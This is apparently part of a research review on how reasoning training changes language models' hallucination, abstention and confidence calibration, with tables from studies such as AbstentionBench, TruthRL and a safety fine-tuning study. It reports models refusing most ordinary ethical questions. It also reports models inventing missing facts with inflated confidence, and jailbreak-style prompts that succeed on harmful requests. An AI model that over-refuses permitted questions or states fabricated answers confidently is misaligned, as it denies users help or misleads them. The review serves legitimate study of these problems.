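Suppose 60% of a model's possible traces lead to one name and 40% to another. Without a trace, a well-calibrated model would give the second name a probability of about 0.4, which a detector could treat as a warning. Once the model has written a trace that leads to the second name, the probability that it repeats that name in the answer is close to 1. The uncertainty is now in which trace the model writes, so a detector can recover it by running the same question several times and comparing the answers.

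Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning raised the R1-distilled Llama's accuracy from 67.4% to 87.9% and made the model far more confident, including when it was wrong. Wrong answers became harder to detect, with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) falling from 78.2% to 70.2%. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

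They then tested eight detectors with several models, prompts and datasets. Detection got worse with reasoning in 440 of 768 combinations (57%), only modestly more than the half expected if reasoning had no effect. Perplexity, a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, became less useful in 64 of its 96 combinations. Two methods that compare repeated answers became less useful in 48 and 56 of their 96, which fits the idea that uncertainty is still visible when traces are compared.

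A model's stated confidence can also mislead. One model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after a chain-of-thought prompt led it to cite "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". When asked repeatedly, it occasionally gave the correct answer, *The Kentuckian*.

Fewer false answers can reach the user even when detection gets worse. In the science test, reasoning reduced wrong answers from 32.6% to 12.1% of all answers. If a detector missed 30% of errors without reasoning and 50% with it (invented figures), undetected errors would still fall from about 10% to 6% of all answers. The improvement in accuracy may also explain part of the fall in AUROC, if reasoning corrects the hesitant mistakes that are easiest to detect and leaves the confident ones.

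## Truthfulness, abstention and reward-model scores

Any definite reply to an unanswerable question is false, however much the model knows. On tests of such questions, models usually decline less often after reasoning training. In RL, this is largely because ordinary rewards give no credit for declining. It is less clear whether reasoning traces also contribute. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues' models trained with and without traces scored within four points of each other. There is almost no direct evidence on reward-model scores.

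### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary information. For example, one gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

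A judge model classifies whether the final response abstains. Abstention is defined broadly, so a reply with a clear caveat or a partial answer can count. The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were fine-tuned from. The pairs were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its R1-distilled version, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on the mathematics and science questions, although s1.1-32B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the answerable ones. The reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the questions.

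These pairs are better matched than most pairs of released models, because each reasoning model started from the assistant in its pair. But no version was trained on the same problems without traces, and the reasoning models also generated reasoning before answering. The 24% therefore combines the effects of the new training problems, the traces and the reasoning before answering.

Reasoning may account for part of the effect. As s1.1's reasoning budget increased from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention did not improve on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable mathematics problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

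The traces often contained doubt that the final answers left out. When the judge could read the traces too, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also more on answerable ones, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt in a trace therefore does not reliably show that a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally represent a problem as unsolvable and still fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

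The clearest evidence about RL comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy after each stage of training. SFT and then DPO raised abstention in most categories, although SFT sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. RL on mathematics and checkable instructions then lowered abstention. The last two copies differ only by the RL stage, so comparing them isolates the effect of RL much better than comparing finished models from different companies. This comparison does not test the effect of including traces in SFT data.

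### RL on problems that all have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied this effect of RL directly. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems had fallen from 30% to 8%. The other models also refused less. The researchers call this decline in refusals the hallucination tax.

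They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by removing a key condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. For example, a problem about the average of five consecutive integers might lose its final sentence, which contained the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged 87% of them correct.

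The reward is 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table gives the result after ordinary RL, then after RL with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics: refused (%) | Unanswerable factual: refused (%) | GSM8K: correct (%) | AMC 2023: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
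| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

For three of the four models, the mixture more than reversed the loss, with a modest drop in accuracy. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and its refusals rose to about 90% when such problems made up 30% of the data.

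A short calculation shows why so small a share can matter. Let $q$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ the probability that the model would solve it if it had an answer. Refusing earns $q$ on average, and attempting an answer earns $(1-q)p$. Refusing therefore pays better when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

In ordinary RL, $q$ is zero and refusing earns no reward. With a 10% mixture, a model that could not tell answerable from unanswerable problems should refuse whenever its chance of success is below about 11%. With a 50% mixture, it should refuse everything. The trained models partly learned to tell them apart, since Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K. The calculation may explain why accuracy fell more on difficult competition problems, and why a 50% mixture reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from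 about 55% to 45%.

The factual results are less convincing. Song and colleagues infer that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge because, after training only on mathematics, they refused questions such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on the factual test. The 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could therefore reflect indiscriminate refusal. The scoring also required the exact words "I don't know", so a model that instead explained why a problem had no solution would get no credit.

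All the versions reasoned before answering, so the experiment shows the effects of the reward and the choice of problems, not of reasoning traces. The same explanation may apply to Yin and colleagues' tool training.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues designed TruthRL for the many questions whose answers the model does not know. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a right-or-wrong reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

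The difference becomes clear once GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. The table shows what happens when a model answers one question four times.

| Four responses | Reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Three-valued | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
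| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | Three-valued | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention always gets the same advantage as a false answer. With three values, it does better than a false answer, and training encourages it whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. (Wei, Yang and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and a correct response as discouraging abstention, but the group with one correct and two wrong answers is a counterexample.)

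Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers, averaged over all four sets, when the models answered without supporting documents.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
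| SFT on answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 |
| SFT on answers and "I don't know" | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| SFT on own traces, some ending in "I don't know" | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

Ordinary RL gave the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, so false answers rose too. TruthRL reduced Llama's false answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Llama got 60% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 38% before training, so it was mainly declining questions it would have got wrong. Qwen lost about four points of accuracy with TruthRL. When the models also had documents to read, TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its false answers from 43.5%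 to 19.4%.

The researchers also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 worked best. That conclusion depends on their truthfulness score, which gives abstentions no credit, just as a reward of 0 does. If each abstention were worth half a point, the version trained with +0.5 would win by 51.6 to 49.2.

### "I don't know" in answers and in traces

Two of the SFT versions in the table come close to a comparison of direct-answer and trace fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. The direct-answer version was trained to give the reference answer, or "I don't know" for unknown questions. The trace version was trained on traces the model had written itself, which led to the correct answer or to "I don't know".

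Without documents, the models gave far fewer false answers after training on direct answers than after training on reasoning traces (33.5% compared with 56.8% for Llama, and 11.3% compared with 48.4% for Qwen). They also gave far fewer correct answers. When Llama attempted an answer, it was right 37% of the time after training on direct answers and 36% after training on traces. For Qwen, the figures were 46% and 33%. With documents, however, Qwen gave more false answers after training on direct answers (35.6%) than after training on traces (30.2%).

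This caution hurt performance on GSM8K, where the direct-answer version declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. The trace version solved 79.5%, close to the 83.0% before training. Training on answers alone seems to have taught the model both to skip its working and to decline too readily.

These results do not show that traces themselves discourage abstention. The model wrote the traces itself, so training on them may have changed it very little. The version of Llama trained on traces is within four points of the starting model on every measure in the table.

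### Rewards for the quality of reasoning

TruthRL checks only the outcome. A grader also rated the reasoning, and its average score on CRAG rose from 50.2% to 56.6% after training. Wei and colleagues infer that rewarding outcomes improves reasoning as well. Most of that rise, however, follows from the larger number of correct answers. Before training, responses with correct answers averaged 92% for reasoning, wrong ones 12.1% and abstentions 0%. If those averages had stayed the same, the new mixture of responses would have scored

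$$0.566 \times 92 + 0.194 \times 12.1 \approx 54.4$$

which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

The researchers then included the reasoning score in the reward in three ways. Adding it to the outcome reward raised the reasoning score to 59.1%, but the truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to 36.1. Multiplying the outcome reward by one plus the reasoning score gave a truthfulness score of 37.0. This formula penalizes wrong answers more when their reasoning is better, because their outcome reward is negative. Counting reasoning only for correct answers gave 35.6. The false-answer rate stayed between 19.1% and 19.4%, so none of the three methods made much difference to hallucination.

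A grader can also misread a trace. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares RL rewards that check every claim in the reasoning, only the final answer, or a short model-written summary of the reasoning. Checking all the reasoning helped on a test with reference documents but hurt on open-ended factual questions, possibly because the checker treated guesses the model later corrected as final false claims. Checking a summary avoids this problem but may miss false statements in the full trace.

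### A wider audit of alignment

Reasoning training may also change behaviour that has little to do with facts. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar questions, but not on factual truthfulness. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers scored only their final outputs.

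The table gives averages for some of the measures, grouped by how developers produced the reasoning models. In the privacy test, the model receives examples of refusals to disclose personal data, followed by a request for such data.

| Measure (%) | Instruction-tuned | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
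| Correct ethical judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethical questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Personal data disclosed | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |

The questions about events after training ended come closest to measuring hallucination, because a model without search usually cannot know the answers. RL and distilled models declined fewer of them than the instruction-tuned models, which fits the AbstentionBench results. The SFT models declined far more, but they also declined 73.6% of questions about events from before their training ended, so they were refusing most questions regardless of whether they could know the answers.

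The audit by Kini and colleagues supports only the conclusion that each kind of training made some behaviours worse. Their summary chart shows reasoning models doing worse on all six dimensions, but it uses different groups of models for different dimensions. For privacy, it shows the SFT models, whose disclosures rose sharply, but the distilled models disclosed less than the instruction-tuned ones.

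The groups also do not isolate training methods. SFT and distillation are the same technique here, since both train a model to reproduce a stronger model's traces. The large gap between them must come from other differences, such as the amount and variety of data. One of the RL models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was already distilled from R1 before RL, so comparing it with an ordinary Qwen assistant does not show the effect of RL alone.

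To explain the changes, the researchers measured the KL divergence between each reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart over whole responses. If $z$ is the trace and $y$ the answer, the total divergence is

$$D(z,y) = D(z) + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[D(y \mid z)\bigr]$$

A long trace can therefore produce a large total even if the answers hardly change. On the toxicity prompts, the divergence was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for an RL model with the same number of parameters. Yet distilled models were on average much less toxic than RL models, so the divergence is a poor measure of harm. The researchers describe this analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

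### Safety training with short traces or none

Experiments on refusing harmful requests compare trace lengths more directly, although refusing a request differs from admitting ignorance. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. They then tried to make the models answer 50 harmful questions, using the plain question and two kinds of persuasive or disguised prompt. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

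| Model | Before | R1 traces | Improved R1 traces | Short traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 38.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 63.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 60.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

Short traces from GPT-4o worked about as well as the longer, improved traces from DeepSeek-R1. A fixed checklist of harmful categories also worked about as well, with averages between 2.7% and 7.3%. Safety training therefore does not seem to need long reasoning.

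The content of the traces mattered more. In many of its original traces, R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over a harmless-looking detail, such as a role the prompt asked it to play. In a smaller experiment, removing these traces along with other risky ones reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other risky ones did not help. R1 produced the improved traces when prompted to refuse immediately and consistently.

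In the version without reasoning, every harmful request was paired with an empty trace and the same one-sentence refusal. This largely failed on the three distilled models but gave Qwen3-14B the lowest attack rate of all. The Qwen3-14B result contradicts Zhang, Loye and colleagues' conclusion that some reasoning is essential. However, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. The empty traces may have suppressed reasoning on other tasks, as they did in Twist and colleagues' experiments. The refusals were also worded differently from those in the other versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the trace.

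### Reward-model scores

No published study appears to have fine-tuned copies of one model on the same answers, with and without traces, and compared their reward-model scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two promising candidates for such a comparison, an assistant that answers directly and one that thinks first, both trained by SFT from the same model and data mix. They would still not be a matched pair, because the thinking version's training data leaves out conversations that have no trace, and that version learns only from the last reply in each training example, while the direct version learns from every reply.

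In the closest result, GPT-4o's judgments split almost evenly between the model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on selected traces and the model they started from. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces.

Any such comparison would depend on whether the reward model's input includes the trace. A reward model trained on finished answers may score thousands of tokens of guesses and corrections unreliably. If the input is only the answer, the score is easier to interpret, but it doesn't reflect false statements in the trace that a user might read.

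Length can also change the score. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's responses with reference responses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B won 59.4% of these comparisons, but 54.7% after a correction for length. Length is harder to separate from quality when both change during training. When Ye and colleagues used RL on health questions, responses grew longer as the reward rose, until they reached the length limit, and the HealthBench Hard score reached 0.446. Some of that gain could come from useful extra advice and some from length alone. Fine-tuning on traces could also raise a reward-model score by making responses longer.

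Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested how well such scores track factual accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards. The first was a judge model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The second was VeriScore, the share of claims supported by documents. The third was 1 if nothing in the response contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | False claims in long answers (%) | False short answers (%) | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length (%) |
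|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The no-contradiction reward gives an abstention the same score as a correct answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps keep the model from declining every question. After training, the model declined 55.2% of questions on PopQA, and the share of correct answers among those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

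Training on the judge's rating slightly increased false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points out of 10. AlpacaEval results are just as poor a measure of truthfulness. The model with the most false claims won 55.0% of its comparisons, and the one with the fewest won 53.9%. Models trained with and without traces could therefore score similarly but differ greatly in how often they make things up.
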